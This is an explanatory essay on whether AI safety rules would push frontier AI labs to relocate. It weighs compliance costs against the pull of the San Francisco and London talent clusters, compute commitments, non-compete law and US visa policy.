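# Would AI Safety Rules Make Frontier Labs Move? What Ties Them to Their Locations

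## What it would mean for an AI lab to leave

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of the day. Perhaps eight or ten companies fit that description, in the United States, Britain, France and China. Governments have begun to write safety rules for them, such as the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. Opponents of strict rules often warn that the labs will leave for another state or country, or that China will end up with the work. How seriously to take the warning depends on what a lab needs to operate and what "leaving" means.

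A lab's main product is a set of model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with access can copy that file, so it crosses borders easily. Producing it takes researchers and compute, the computing capacity for training and running models. People in the field often count compute in equivalents of one Nvidia H100 chip. The chips sit in data centres, many of which belong to hyperscalers, the few very large cloud and data centre owners such as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion after reading the share prospectus the company filed that autumn.

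### Where the labs are

The leading developers had their head offices and main research sites in these places in late 2026:

| Developer | Head office | Main research sites |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | San Francisco | San Francisco, London |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | San Francisco, London |
| Google DeepMind | London (its parent, Alphabet, is in Mountain View, California) | London, Mountain View |
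| Meta | Menlo Park, California | Menlo Park |
| SpaceX (its AI unit is the former xAI) | Starbase, Texas | Palo Alto, California |
| Mistral | Paris | Paris |
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou, China | Hangzhou, Beijing |
| Alibaba | Hangzhou, China | Hangzhou, Beijing |

Five of the eight labs have American owners, and all five do research in the San Francisco Bay Area. An address in a table can mislead, though, because a company's state of incorporation doesn't determine where its staff work. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for example, gives San Francisco as the head office and Delaware as the state of incorporation, which is a common arrangement.

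SpaceX is a more extreme case. Elon Musk's AI developer xAI merged into it in February 2026 and was renamed SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). Musk has since announced another name, SpaceXSI, without giving a date for the change (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order*). SpaceX is incorporated in Texas and has its head office there, in Starbase (SpaceX, 2026, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*). The AI business is based in Palo Alto, California, close to Silicon Valley's engineers, and has its industrial sites in Memphis, Tennessee, where it found land and power (CoStar, *Inside the real estate supporting SpaceX's growth ambitions*). Laws in Texas, California and Tennessee could each reach a different part of the lab.

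### Five things people call leaving

In a **legal move**, a company files papers to change its place of incorporation or registered headquarters, while its staff and operations stay where they are.

**Real relocation** means moving the research staff, leadership or computing that a lab's work depends on. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that to escape the American government's leverage completely, a lab would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it. If it moved its offices but kept renting computing from American cloud companies, Washington could still enforce restrictions through those companies.

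A lab can also **train elsewhere**, keeping its people in place and running some of the training in another jurisdiction's data centres. Moving one step of training abroad to escape a rule about that step is a much smaller change than moving all of the lab's computing, which would amount to real relocation.

**Market withdrawal** means delaying or withholding a product in a jurisdiction without moving any operations. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) gives the example of Apple and Meta, which both held new AI models back from Europe and blamed its regulatory environment. European customers bear the loss. Withholding a model from Europe is no evidence that a company would move any of its engineers.

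The last sense is **displacement**, in which activity shrinks under a rule at home and grows at rivals elsewhere, although no company moves. Arguments about China are usually about displacement, even when the people making them talk of companies fleeing. *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, blames the rules of America's allies for weakening American AI companies. It cites a RAND estimate that Chinese language models went from 3 to 13 percent of the global market in the two months after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Lost market share is evidence of displacement only if the rule caused the loss, but this shift followed the release of a cheap and capable model, and the biggest gains came in developing countries,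 where European rules do not govern what people may use.

### When a move would pay

Many AI laws apply wherever a model is offered, so a lab that moves may still have to follow them. The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company places on the EU market or puts into service there, and systems whose outputs people use there (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Policy*). A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

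An inequality helps to keep the considerations apart. A lab gains by moving only if

*R* − *r* > *M* + *P* + *C* + *K* + *A*

with every term covering the same stretch of years.

- *R* is the cost of the rule at home: tests, paperwork, delays, the risk of fines, and the value of anything that the rule forbids outright.
- *r* is the regulatory cost that the lab still bears after the move, either because the old rule follows the product or because the new country has rules of its own.
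- *M* is the cost of the move itself, including the months in which rivals carry on working and the lab does not.
- *P* is lost productivity. Some staff will refuse to go. Those who do go lose the benefit of agglomeration, the gain that firms and workers get from being near others in the same field.
- *C* is lost compute: chips that cannot follow the lab, or capacity that costs more or arrives later at the new address.
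- *K* is lost capital, from investors who will not fund the lab abroad or who want a higher return for doing so.
- *A* is lost market access, for instance when a government stops buying from a lab that has become foreign.

Suppose a rule costs a lab $500 million a year, and the lab would still pay $400 million of that after moving abroad because it plans to keep selling at home. Moving then saves it $100 million a year. If the move also raised the price of compute by 1 percent for a lab with commitments on Anthropic's scale, the loss under *C* alone would be $8 billion, or eighty years of savings.

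The figures for the rule are invented, and real estimates vary widely. For the EU act, Yew and colleagues cite one estimate of up to €400,000 to bring some systems into compliance, a negligible amount for a frontier lab. They also cite an estimate of up to 17 percent of development costs, which would clearly be significant. Fines under the act can reach €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue.

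A ban on training runs above a certain size within a country could reverse the result. *R* would then include the profit from every model the lab could no longer build there, and *r* might be close to zero if the ban still allowed the sale of models trained abroad. The relocation claim is therefore weakest for disclosure duties that attach to sales, and it deserves more attention when someone proposes a hard limit on development in one place.

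Even a lab for which the inequality holds may have a cheaper option than moving. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging where *or how* an activity is done so that a stricter rule no longer applies to it, and changing how it is done often costs less. Yew and colleagues collect cases from other industries in which companies did this without having to move. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals, which gave them similar seeds outside the legal definition. Chrysler set the distance between the wheels of one of its 2001 models so that the vehicle counted as a light truck under American environmental rules. Yew and colleagues expect AI companies to try the same with the EU act, for example by adding a human reviewer to an automated system and arguing that the result is no longer an "AI system".

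### What pollution rules did to factories

Economists have spent decades studying a similar claim, the pollution haven hypothesis, which holds that when one country tightens its environmental rules, dirty industry moves to countries with laxer ones. The evidence for it is weaker than intuition suggests. In *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, Dechezlepretre and Sato (2017) reviewed the literature and found statistically significant short-run adverse effects on trade, employment, plant location and productivity, mostly in a limited set of pollution- and energy-intensive sectors. These effects were small compared with general trends in production.

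Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, asked why the effect was so hard to find. They studied 382 American manufacturing industries from 1978 to 1992, comparing each industry's spending on pollution control, relative to its spending on materials, with its net imports (imports minus exports, as a share of its shipments). If regulation pushes production abroad, net imports should rise with control costs. They allowed for tariffs, use of skilled labour and capital, and fixed differences between industries and between years. Across all industries together, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. A 20 percent rise in an industry's environmental costs went with a rise of less than 1 percent in its net imports.

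The average hid a large difference between industries. Ederington and colleagues used three measures of how hard an industry was to move: the cost of shipping its product, its fixed investment in plant, and how closely its firms clustered geographically, as a proxy for agglomeration. In industries that were easy to move on all three measures, an extra percentage point of environmental cost was associated with a rise of 1.5 points in net imports, compared with 0.2 points in industries that were hard to move. The corresponding elasticities (the percentage change in net imports for a 1 percent change in cost) were 0.32 and 0.04.

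They also tested the usual explanation for the missing effect, that environmental costs are too small to matter. These costs did average only about 1 percent of spending on materials, but the industries with the highest costs responded no more strongly than the rest, and if anything less. That difference nearly disappeared once the economists accounted for mobility, because the dirtiest industries were also among the hardest to move.

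They also found that higher American costs raised net imports from developing countries but had no significant effect on trade with other rich ones. One reason they suggest is that companies expect countries with similar standards to catch up, so the saving from a move would not last. A lab considering a move from one rich democracy to another would also have to guess whether the new country's rules would catch up.

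Ederington and colleagues thought their reasoning would apply to any kind of regulation, but there are problems with applying it to AI labs. Of their three measures, fixed plant mattered most, and it was the only one that stayed statistically significant when they tested all three together. Clustering was never significant. They caution that their clustering index is imperfect, since an industry can cluster around a local advantage within its home country and still be able to move abroad. Even so, the study is decent evidence that heavy investment in buildings keeps an industry from moving, but poor evidence that clustering does.

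Frontier labs give mixed results on these measures. Their product costs almost nothing to ship, which should make them very mobile, but their computing depends on some of the most expensive buildings in the world. The economists Irfan Saleem and Giray Gozgor, in ProMarket's *Concerns About Green Regulation Pushing Industry to Pollution Havens May Be Overstated* (2026), count technology companies among the footloose industries, along with finance. That is fair for a software firm whose assets are people and code, but it seems a poor description of a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in compute commitments.

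The pollution studies measure net imports, which rise just as much when a factory stays and loses its customers to a foreign competitor as when it moves abroad. *Pollution Havens* (2022), a paper from Oxford's Smith School, lists four studies of American trade, including one by Ederington and colleagues, that all found that stricter policy raises net imports. It adds that none of them considered how or where foreign production changed. The four results are therefore better evidence that foreign production displaced American production than that factories moved. Saleem and Gozgor write that even when cement and steel plants cannot move, production may still shift abroad through lower output at home, postponed investment and more imports. A lab that cannot move could lose ground to foreign competitors in the same way, so proof that labs cannot leave would not settle the argument about China.

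### Arbitrage when the product is digital

Lancieri and colleagues start from the fact that online services are harder to stop at a border than physical goods such as cement. They describe regulation as a game in three steps. First, a government regulates some conduct inside its borders. Companies then comply, withdraw from the market, or evade, which here means only moving the activity to a place with lighter rules while still hoping to supply the customers left behind. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad.

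Google Books is their example of evasion that worked. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence in copyright law, and Europeans could still use the service. European copyright law did not apply to the copying because it took place outside Europe.

Lancieri and colleagues judge such evasion by digital companies to be "relatively rare", partly because companies expect governments to respond by extending the reach of their rules. After an American appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which obliges American companies to produce data wherever it is stored. The EU gave its AI Act similar reach from the start. A company that expects such a response will set *r* close to *R* in the inequality before it moves anything.

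The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU. Developers therefore have some reason to train outside Europe and sell inside it, as Google did with its scanners. This incentive comes from only one rule, and it gives researchers no reason to move.

Other governments can make evasion more attractive by competing for the business. Ireland offered technology companies low taxes and light regulation within the EU. It gained well-paid jobs and exports, which gave it a reason to keep pleasing the companies while other member states bore the costs. In a shorter account of their work, Lancieri and colleagues read President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded Biden-era safety measures, as a possible invitation to shift operations *to* the United States.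 That gives a lab in Paris an incentive to move, but an American lab would have to find somewhere even more permissive, at least until a state or a later administration tightened the rules.

Their account is weaker on what a lab needs to operate. Using GPT-4 as their example, they expected access to good data to become the main bottleneck and the chip shortage to ease. Compute commitments of $800 billion at a single company suggest that chips are still a very large constraint. Which constraint is greater affects mobility, because a company can copy a dataset far more easily than it can move a data centre. They also name data and chips as the two main barriers to training a large model, but not the need for people who know how to do it.

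## Why AI researchers gather in the San Francisco Bay Area and London

Chips and data are of little use without people who know how to train a model, and a large share of those people live around San Francisco or London. A lab that moved away from them would lose productivity, which is *P* in the inequality. Ederington and colleagues found no sign that clustering kept factories in place, but their index was crude, and economists have more direct evidence about inventors.

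### Why firms settle near their rivals

In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall observed that an industry tends to stay where it has settled because people in the same trade gain so much from being near each other. *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (Gilson, 1999) builds on this idea to explain Silicon Valley's success. Economists usually attribute the gains from clustering to a shared labour market, specialised suppliers and investors, and the spread of know-how.

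Employers go where the skilled workers are, and a place with several employers who want those skills attracts more workers. Workers in a cluster also run less risk, because someone whose employer fails can find another job without moving house. Gilson notes that employers therefore need to pay less to compensate workers for that risk.

Several people at the frontier labs have changed employers without having to change cities. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in the same city in 2021. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and left about six months later for Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco company started by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. In January 2026, some of Murati's co-founders returned to OpenAI.

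Suppliers are close by too. *AI's Role in San Francisco's Economic Recovery* (Egan, 2026), by the city's chief economist, divides the local industry into layers. Chip designers such as Nvidia (outside the city) are at the bottom, followed by the hyperscalers, then OpenAI and Anthropic, then data companies such as Scale and Databricks, and finally companies such as Harvey and Perplexity that build applications on models. Being near suppliers probably matters less to a frontier lab than to a start-up. Nvidia sells to customers on several continents, and a data company can serve a lab in another country by contract. Investors are a stronger tie, because so much of the money for AI is American.

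Know-how is the least obvious gain from being in the same place, since research papers and code can be shared instantly. Gilson explains why location still matters by distinguishing information, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from having done the work. A paper can describe a model's architecture, but it is much less help to an engineer who has to decide, halfway through an expensive training run, whether an odd-looking curve is harmless or a reason to stop. Someone who has been through several such runs takes that judgement to their next job. Labs have also become more secretive about their methods, so hiring is now one of the main ways to learn what a rival knows.

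These factors explain why AI companies are near each other, but not why they are in San Francisco. Gilson suggests that a cluster's location may depend on minor accidents at its start. OpenAI's founders already worked in the Bay Area, and DeepMind's lived in London. A cluster could therefore form elsewhere in principle, but starting one would be difficult for any one lab because it would have to move before the others.

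### California's refusal to enforce non-compete agreements

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from joining or starting a competitor for some period after leaving. California law voids these agreements. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco cites Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which covers any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business.

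Gilson argued that California's ban on non-competes, which Massachusetts enforced, helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district outside Boston. AnnaLee Saxenian, a scholar of regional planning, had already found that Californian engineers changed jobs often and carried knowledge between firms, while those around Boston tended to stay with one employer. She attributed this to business culture, but Gilson thought the difference in law came before the difference in culture. California had adopted its ban in the 1870s, while sorting out a legal system inherited from Spain, Mexico and England, so nobody designed it to help technology companies.

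The ban also solves a problem that firms would struggle to solve themselves, because it stops every employer from using non-competes. Each would like to keep its own engineers and hire everyone else's, but if they all used non-competes, less knowledge would spread and the whole region would suffer.

The evidence for this argument is suggestive at best. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that a man in California's computer industry was 56 percent more likely to change jobs in a given month than the average Californian. But the same law covers both groups, so the law alone cannot explain the difference. The article also reports that by 1981, managers who had worked on both coasts had noticed faster turnover in California. That comparison is more useful, though the two coasts differed in many other ways.

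A major AI cluster grew in London even though English courts enforce non-competes that they consider reasonable. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes to keep some departing British staff out of the industry for as long as a year, on full pay. It seems that a ban on non-competes can speed up the movement of knowledge but isn't necessary for a cluster to form.

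California's ban on non-competes makes leaving the state riskier for a lab, but also gives it a reason to leave. Researchers who don't want to move can join a nearby rival the following week, so announcing a relocation would attract recruiters. A lab that moved somewhere that allows non-competes could hold on to its staff more tightly afterwards, though researchers would presumably notice this before agreeing to go. Trade secret law already gives Californian employers some protection. In 2025, for example, xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had obtained xAI's secrets by hiring its employees.

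### What inventors gain from a large cluster

*The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) provides the best estimate of the productivity at stake. In Moretti's data, the ten largest computer science clusters held 69 percent of American inventors in the field. He wanted to know whether large clusters make inventors more productive or attract those who were already productive.

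He followed 109,846 inventors through their patents between 1971 and 2007, and measured a cluster by the number of other inventors working in the same field and city. Because the same inventors appear year after year, he could compare each one's output before and after their cluster changed, which removes fixed differences in talent. Inventors who moved to a larger cluster produced more and better patents. The increase appeared after the move, which counts against the idea that they moved because their careers were already improving.

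People choose where to move, however, so Moretti also studied a cluster that shrank for reasons outside the control of the inventors he was measuring. Digital photography destroyed the main business of Kodak, the film company based in Rochester, New York, and between 1996 and 2007 the number of inventors in Rochester fell by about half relative to other cities. The output of Rochester inventors who had never worked for Kodak fell by about a fifth relative to that of inventors elsewhere.

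Across the whole sample, the elasticity of patents with respect to cluster size was about 0.07 (0.0676 in his main estimate). In other words, a cluster 10 percent larger went with about 0.7 percent more patents per inventor each year. For a researcher who moves to a cluster a tenth the size, the formula gives

new output ÷ old output = (1/10)^0.0676 ≈ 0.86

The researcher loses about 14 percent of their output. A lab whose whole staff suffered that loss would need about 17 percent more researchers to restore its original output. This is a serious disadvantage for a company competing with two or three close rivals, but a burdensome enough rule could outweigh it.

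Evidence from Rochester suggests that the loss could be much larger. With an elasticity of 0.07, halving a cluster should reduce its inventors' output by about 5 percent, but Rochester's inventors lost about four times that. If the Rochester figures held generally, the elasticity would be around 0.3, and moving to a cluster a tenth the size would roughly halve a researcher's output. The collapse of a dominant employer hurts a city in other ways, though, so 0.07 is the safer figure for a lab that moves to a small but healthy cluster.

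It is hard to say whether the effect would be larger or smaller for AI researchers. Frontier labs patent little of what matters to them. Their researchers produce better models and training methods, which the labs mostly keep secret, and their output depends heavily on how much compute each of them can use. Patent counts may also exaggerate the effect of clusters, if companies file more patents when competitors are nearby. The effect could be smaller today because Moretti's data end before video calls and shared code repositories became routine, but it could also be larger because tacit knowledge is important in training large models.

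An inventor who moves alone leaves behind nearly all their local colleagues, while a lab that moved together would bring several thousand of them along. The lab would still lose contact with people at other companies and could no longer hire them easily.

### How concentrated the field is

Estimates of the Bay Area's share of AI activity run from 13 to 91 percent, depending on what people count. *Mapping the AI economy* (2025), from the Brookings think tank, used job postings that mention AI skills. An earlier Brookings analysis, *New data shows that without intervention, generative AI jobs will continue to cluster*, used only postings for generative AI, which produces text and images. *Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (2026), from the property firm CBRE, counted workers with AI skills. Hong's *The AI boom made San Francisco so crowded* (2026) used a figure from a website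 that tracks tech job openings. The trade magazine Site Selection sorted the world's 500 most highly capitalised AI companies by city. Gil's *Unicorn Market Cap 2026* (2026) added up the value of private generative AI companies worth at least $1 billion.

| What they counted | Bay Area share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US job postings that mention AI skills | 13% | Brookings |
| Workers with AI skills in the US and Canada, June 2026 | 13% | CBRE |
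| US job postings in generative AI, year to July 2023 | nearly 25% | Brookings |
| The world's 500 most highly capitalised AI companies | at least 29% | Site Selection |
| Open AI jobs in the US, August 2026 | over 40% (San Francisco) | Hong |
| Value of private generative AI companies worldwide, end of 2025 | 91% | Gil |

The lower figures mostly count people who use AI. CBS News reported that over half of the 2024 job postings asking for AI skills were outside computing, in fields such as marketing and finance. The 91 percent figure comes from an investor's blog and is not a share of talent. It mostly reflects the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, assigns each company's entire value to one city, and leaves out Google and Meta because they are public. None of the six measures counts frontier researchers, but given where the five American-owned labs do their research, those researchers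 are probably much more concentrated than the 13 percent in the broad counts suggests.

Estimates of *P* depend on which workers are counted. CBRE counted about 99,000 AI workers in the Bay Area, 68,000 around New York and 33,000 in Toronto. With Moretti's elasticity, a researcher who moved from the Bay Area to New York would lose between 2 and 3 percent of their output, and one who moved to Toronto would lose about 7 percent. These penalties are small, but they are based on a count that gives someone who uses AI to plan advertising the same weight as someone who trains models. A frontier researcher would lose a far larger share of their useful colleagues by moving.

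The labs' leases suggest that they expect to stay in San Francisco. According to Kaufman's *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk* (2026), Anthropic had 160 people in one San Francisco building in 2023. It now has nearly a million square feet in the city's Financial District, including a building on a 13-year lease that it will occupy in stages during 2027. Its staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in late September 2026. OpenAI has leased about as much space over the past two years, which made it the city's second-largest office tenant, after Google, Hong reports. AI companies signed over half of the city's new office leases in the second quarter of 2026, according to CoStar's *AI firms account for most new office leases* (2026). They occupied about 7 percent of San Francisco's office space in March, compared with 4 percent in San Jose and less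 than 1 percent in New York, according to figures from the broker JLL cited in The Real Deal (2026).

A lease does little to hold a lab in place. Assuming rent of $100 per square foot a year, a million square feet for 13 years would cost $1.3 billion, which is tiny compared with Anthropic's compute commitments. The leases are better evidence of where labs prefer to be. The average asking rent for a home in the San Francisco area reached $4,600 a month in 2026, and CBRE found that the area's average technology wage, $195,142, was the highest in North America. If a lab with 5,300 employees could pay each of them $50,000 less in a cheaper city, staying would cost it $265 million a year. Labs that accept such costs presumably think the location is worth more than they are paying for it, and a safety rule that cost less than the difference would not move them.

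Technology companies can still move work out of a cluster. Egan found that San Francisco lost 17,900 technology jobs in 2023–25, even as AI investment boomed. Older technology companies have kept reducing the share of their payroll spent in the city. The San Francisco Controller's Office's *Status of the San Francisco Economy* (2026) reports that technology employment was growing only modestly by the summer of 2026 and that more than 30 percent of office space was still empty. A mature company can therefore spread its workforce without giving up its headquarters, and AI labs may do the same when they are older, though there is little sign of it yet. Brookings found that AI work had spread only modestly beyond the main centres, and its 2023 analysis cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that most disruptive technologies of the past twenty years stayed highly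 concentrated where they began.

### How London kept DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis has said that early investors wanted the company in Silicon Valley. He thought London was a better place to hire, because British and European universities produced excellent scientists and few companies there were competing for them. When Google, which is based in California, bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis wanted the lab to stay in London, and Google kept it there.

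In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its AI research group in California, and put Hassabis in charge of both. This placed Google's most important research under a leader in London, even though the company had strong reasons to consolidate near its own headquarters. Moving the London staff would probably have meant losing many of them, and Google evidently chose not to try.

Other American companies then came to London for the people DeepMind had attracted and trained. OpenAI chose the city for its first office abroad in 2023, and in February 2026 it announced plans to make it its largest research hub outside the United States. Anthropic also opened an office there in 2023. After hiring Suleyman to run its consumer AI business, Microsoft set up a London AI centre in 2024 under Jordan Hoffmann, a former DeepMind researcher. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing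 systems, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, also in London.

London has far more frontier research than its share of company headquarters suggests. Site Selection found 19 of the top 500 AI companies in London, compared with 70 in San Francisco, 44 in New York and 23 in Beijing. The most valuable British company on the list was Nscale, which builds data centres. DeepMind is not listed as a British company because Alphabet owns it, and the London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic are not listed either.

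### Labs that grew up elsewhere

Some good labs have appeared outside clusters, which suggests that clusters matter less than Marshall's theory implies. DeepSeek developed in Hangzhou, which has five of Site Selection's 500 companies, and Mistral in Paris, which has seven. DeepSeek is the stronger counterexample because its R1 model came close to the best American systems in January 2025, while Mistral has usually been further behind.

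Paris had a small AI cluster of its own before Mistral existed. Mistral's founders came from it: Arthur Mensch from DeepMind's Paris office, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix from the AI laboratory that Meta had opened in Paris in 2015. American companies had gone to France to hire graduates of its strong mathematics schools, and they trained the people who later founded a French competitor.

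DeepSeek is harder to explain this way. Liang Wenfeng, who studied at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, founded it in 2023 with money and chips from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. It hired mostly from Chinese universities, often people early in their careers. Alibaba is also based in Hangzhou, and DeepSeek had staff in Beijing, which is a large cluster too. But few of its researchers could have picked up tacit knowledge by working at OpenAI or Anthropic. They learned a good deal from published work instead, and DeepSeek's first large language model largely followed the design of Meta's openly released Llama. The company then developed efficient training methods that labs elsewhere studied closely. A talented team with enough compute can evidently succeed outside San Francisco, at least while others publish enough to learn from.

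These cases are decent evidence that strict rules in California or Britain would not stop new labs from forming elsewhere. They are much weaker evidence on whether an existing lab could move. Liang and Mensch started with small teams of people who already lived nearby or wanted to. Anthropic would have to persuade thousands of employees to move their households, and OpenAI and Google would be ready to hire anyone who declined.

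Labs have found it easier to go to the researchers than to make the researchers move. In December 2024 OpenAI hired Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai from Google DeepMind's Zurich office and opened its own office there with them. Meta hired all three the following summer. A lab that disliked Californian rules could do the same on a larger scale, leaving its present staff where they are and placing new hires in London or Zurich. Over several years that could become real relocation without any single decision to leave. But a Californian rule would still cover the work if it applied to the company or its models rather than to where its researchers work.

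## How immigration policy moves AI researchers between countries

Most leading AI researchers in the United States earned their first degree in another country. Of the top researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 31 percent earned their first degree in the United States, 27 percent in China, and 11 percent each in India and Europe (Sheehan and Zhuang 2025, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*). A lab in San Francisco therefore needs the federal government to let many of its recruits into the country. Visa rules can push research abroad even without safety laws, which makes them a useful comparison.

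### From student visa to green card

A typical foreign researcher arrives on an F-1 student visa to earn a doctorate. After graduating, they can work temporarily under Optional Practical Training (OPT). They then need a longer-term status, usually an H-1B or an O-1, and many eventually apply for a green card, which gives permanent residence.

| Status | What it allows | Where the route can break |
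|---|---|---|
| F-1, then OPT | Study, then up to 36 months of work for science graduates | A consulate refuses the visa, or OPT runs out before another status begins |
| H-1B | Three years' work for a sponsoring employer, usually renewable once | The applicant loses the lottery, or loses the job and finds no new sponsor within about 60 days |
| O-1 | Up to three years' work, with extensions, for people of "extraordinary ability" | The applicant lacks the right kind of evidence |
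| Green card | Permanent residence and a free choice of employer | Limits per country create long queues, above all for Indians and Chinese |

For most people, the H-1B is the step most likely to fail. PTI's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026) notes that the government issues 65,000 of these visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees. Employers usually want far more. Officials used to choose applicants at random, but in early 2026 they began to weight the lottery by pay. A job at the highest of four wage levels now gets four entries, and a job at the lowest gets one. This helps frontier labs, which pay very well. Universities are exempt from the lottery.

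The O-1 visa has no annual limit, so it suits a lab's best-known hires. An applicant without a major prize must normally provide at least three of eight kinds of evidence, such as influential publications, a high salary or experience of judging other people's research. This is easy for a much-cited academic but may be harder for an engineer who has spent five years on a lab's secret training code, even if the lab values the engineer more.

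These rules would also complicate a lab's move. An H-1B covers a particular job in a particular area, so a lab that left San Francisco for Texas would have to file new paperwork for each H-1B worker. For some employees partway through a green card application, the lab might also have to show again that it could not find a qualified American for the job, this time in the new area. If the lab went abroad, employees waiting for a green card would often have to choose between staying with the lab and getting the card, and its American employees would need visas. In the inequality, these complications add to both *M*, the cost of the move, and *P*, the loss of productivity when people refuse to go.

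### The $100,000 fee

On 19 September 2025 President Trump signed a proclamation that barred new H-1B workers from entering the country unless their employer paid $100,000. The fee did not apply to people who switched to an H-1B while already in the United States, moved to a new H-1B employer or extended their stay, according to Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026). Employers could also ask for an exemption in the national interest. A lab would normally pay no fee to hire a foreign student graduating from Stanford, but would owe $100,000 for an equally good graduate living in Zurich.

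Twenty states sued over the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. On 8 June 2026 Leo Sorokin, a federal judge in Massachusetts, ruled that the fee was a tax that Congress had never authorised (CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026)). He briefly suspended his ruling so the government could appeal, and officials kept collecting the fee in the meantime (National Law Review). On 24 July the federal appeals court in Boston refused to let them keep collecting it.

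The appeals court decided only that the government had not justified emergency relief and has yet to rule on the fee itself, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Another district court has found that the president did have the power to impose the fee, and that case is before the appeals court in Washington, D.C., according to the law firm Littler. On 18 September 2026 Trump renewed the proclamation until 21 September 2027, but at the end of September 2026 the government still could not collect the fee. Brown Immigration Law's *Stay Permitting Collection of the $100K H-1B Fee Denied by First Circuit* expects the appeal to run into 2027 and then probably go to the Supreme Court.

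The fee seems to have changed behaviour while it lasted, though probably not much at frontier labs. According to administration figures reported by Legal 500, officials approved just over 700 petitions for which employers had paid the fee, which would come to about $70 million. New H-1B applications at consulates fell by 97 percent. Large outsourcing companies entered 2,055 people in the lottery, down from 24,946, and the share of entries for people with American master's degrees or doctorates rose from 45 to 66 percent. Employers apparently turned to graduates who were already in the country and therefore exempt. But the new weighting by pay arrived at about the same time and would have discouraged outsourcing companies even without the fee.

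A $100,000 fee is about half the average technology wage in the Bay Area, and much less than half of what a frontier lab pays a good researcher. Two newer proposals could do more damage because they would apply to people already in the United States. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* would charge $103,265 for every petition that falls under the annual limit. The department's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) would charge $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for each later one. These fees would total $203,265 for a science graduate who took OPT, extended it once and then obtained an H-1B.

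Labs could afford the proposed fees for people they were sure about, but the OPT fee would apply earlier in a researcher's career. According to Shen (2026), in the US Chamber of Commerce's objection to the rule, *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training*, the university would have to pay the fee before it could recommend a student for the scheme. Few universities or start-ups would spend $70,000 on a 24-year-old of uncertain promise, and many of the people whom labs hire at 30 got their first experience through OPT. Shen also argues that the law lets the department recover only the cost of processing applications, and that the proposed fees bear no relation to that cost. A similar argument defeated the $100,000 fee, so these proposals may well end up in court too.

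### How arrivals can collapse while researchers stay

*Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone.

The chart behind the headline shows net flow, which is arrivals minus departures, so an 89 percent fall does not mean that 89 percent fewer people came. Net flow is much more volatile than arrivals. If 1,000 researchers arrive in a year and 700 leave, the net gain is 300. If arrivals then drop by a fifth, to 800, while departures stay the same, the net gain falls to 100, a drop of two-thirds.

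The underlying numbers are also small. The American figure peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025. These are twelve-month averages of what appear to be monthly counts, so the net gain fell from about 3,900 people in 2022 to about 310 in 2025. In the same dataset, 220,520 AI authors and inventors live in the United States. Migration added almost 2 percent to this group in 2022 and about 0.1 percent in 2025, but the group did not shrink.

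The data come from Zeki, a company that identifies people outside China by their visible output, such as papers, datasets and models. This method will tend to miss people at labs that no longer publish much, and newcomers who have not yet produced anything. The H-1B fee cannot explain most of the decline, since the net flow had been falling since its 2022 peak and the fee applied only in the last months of 2025.

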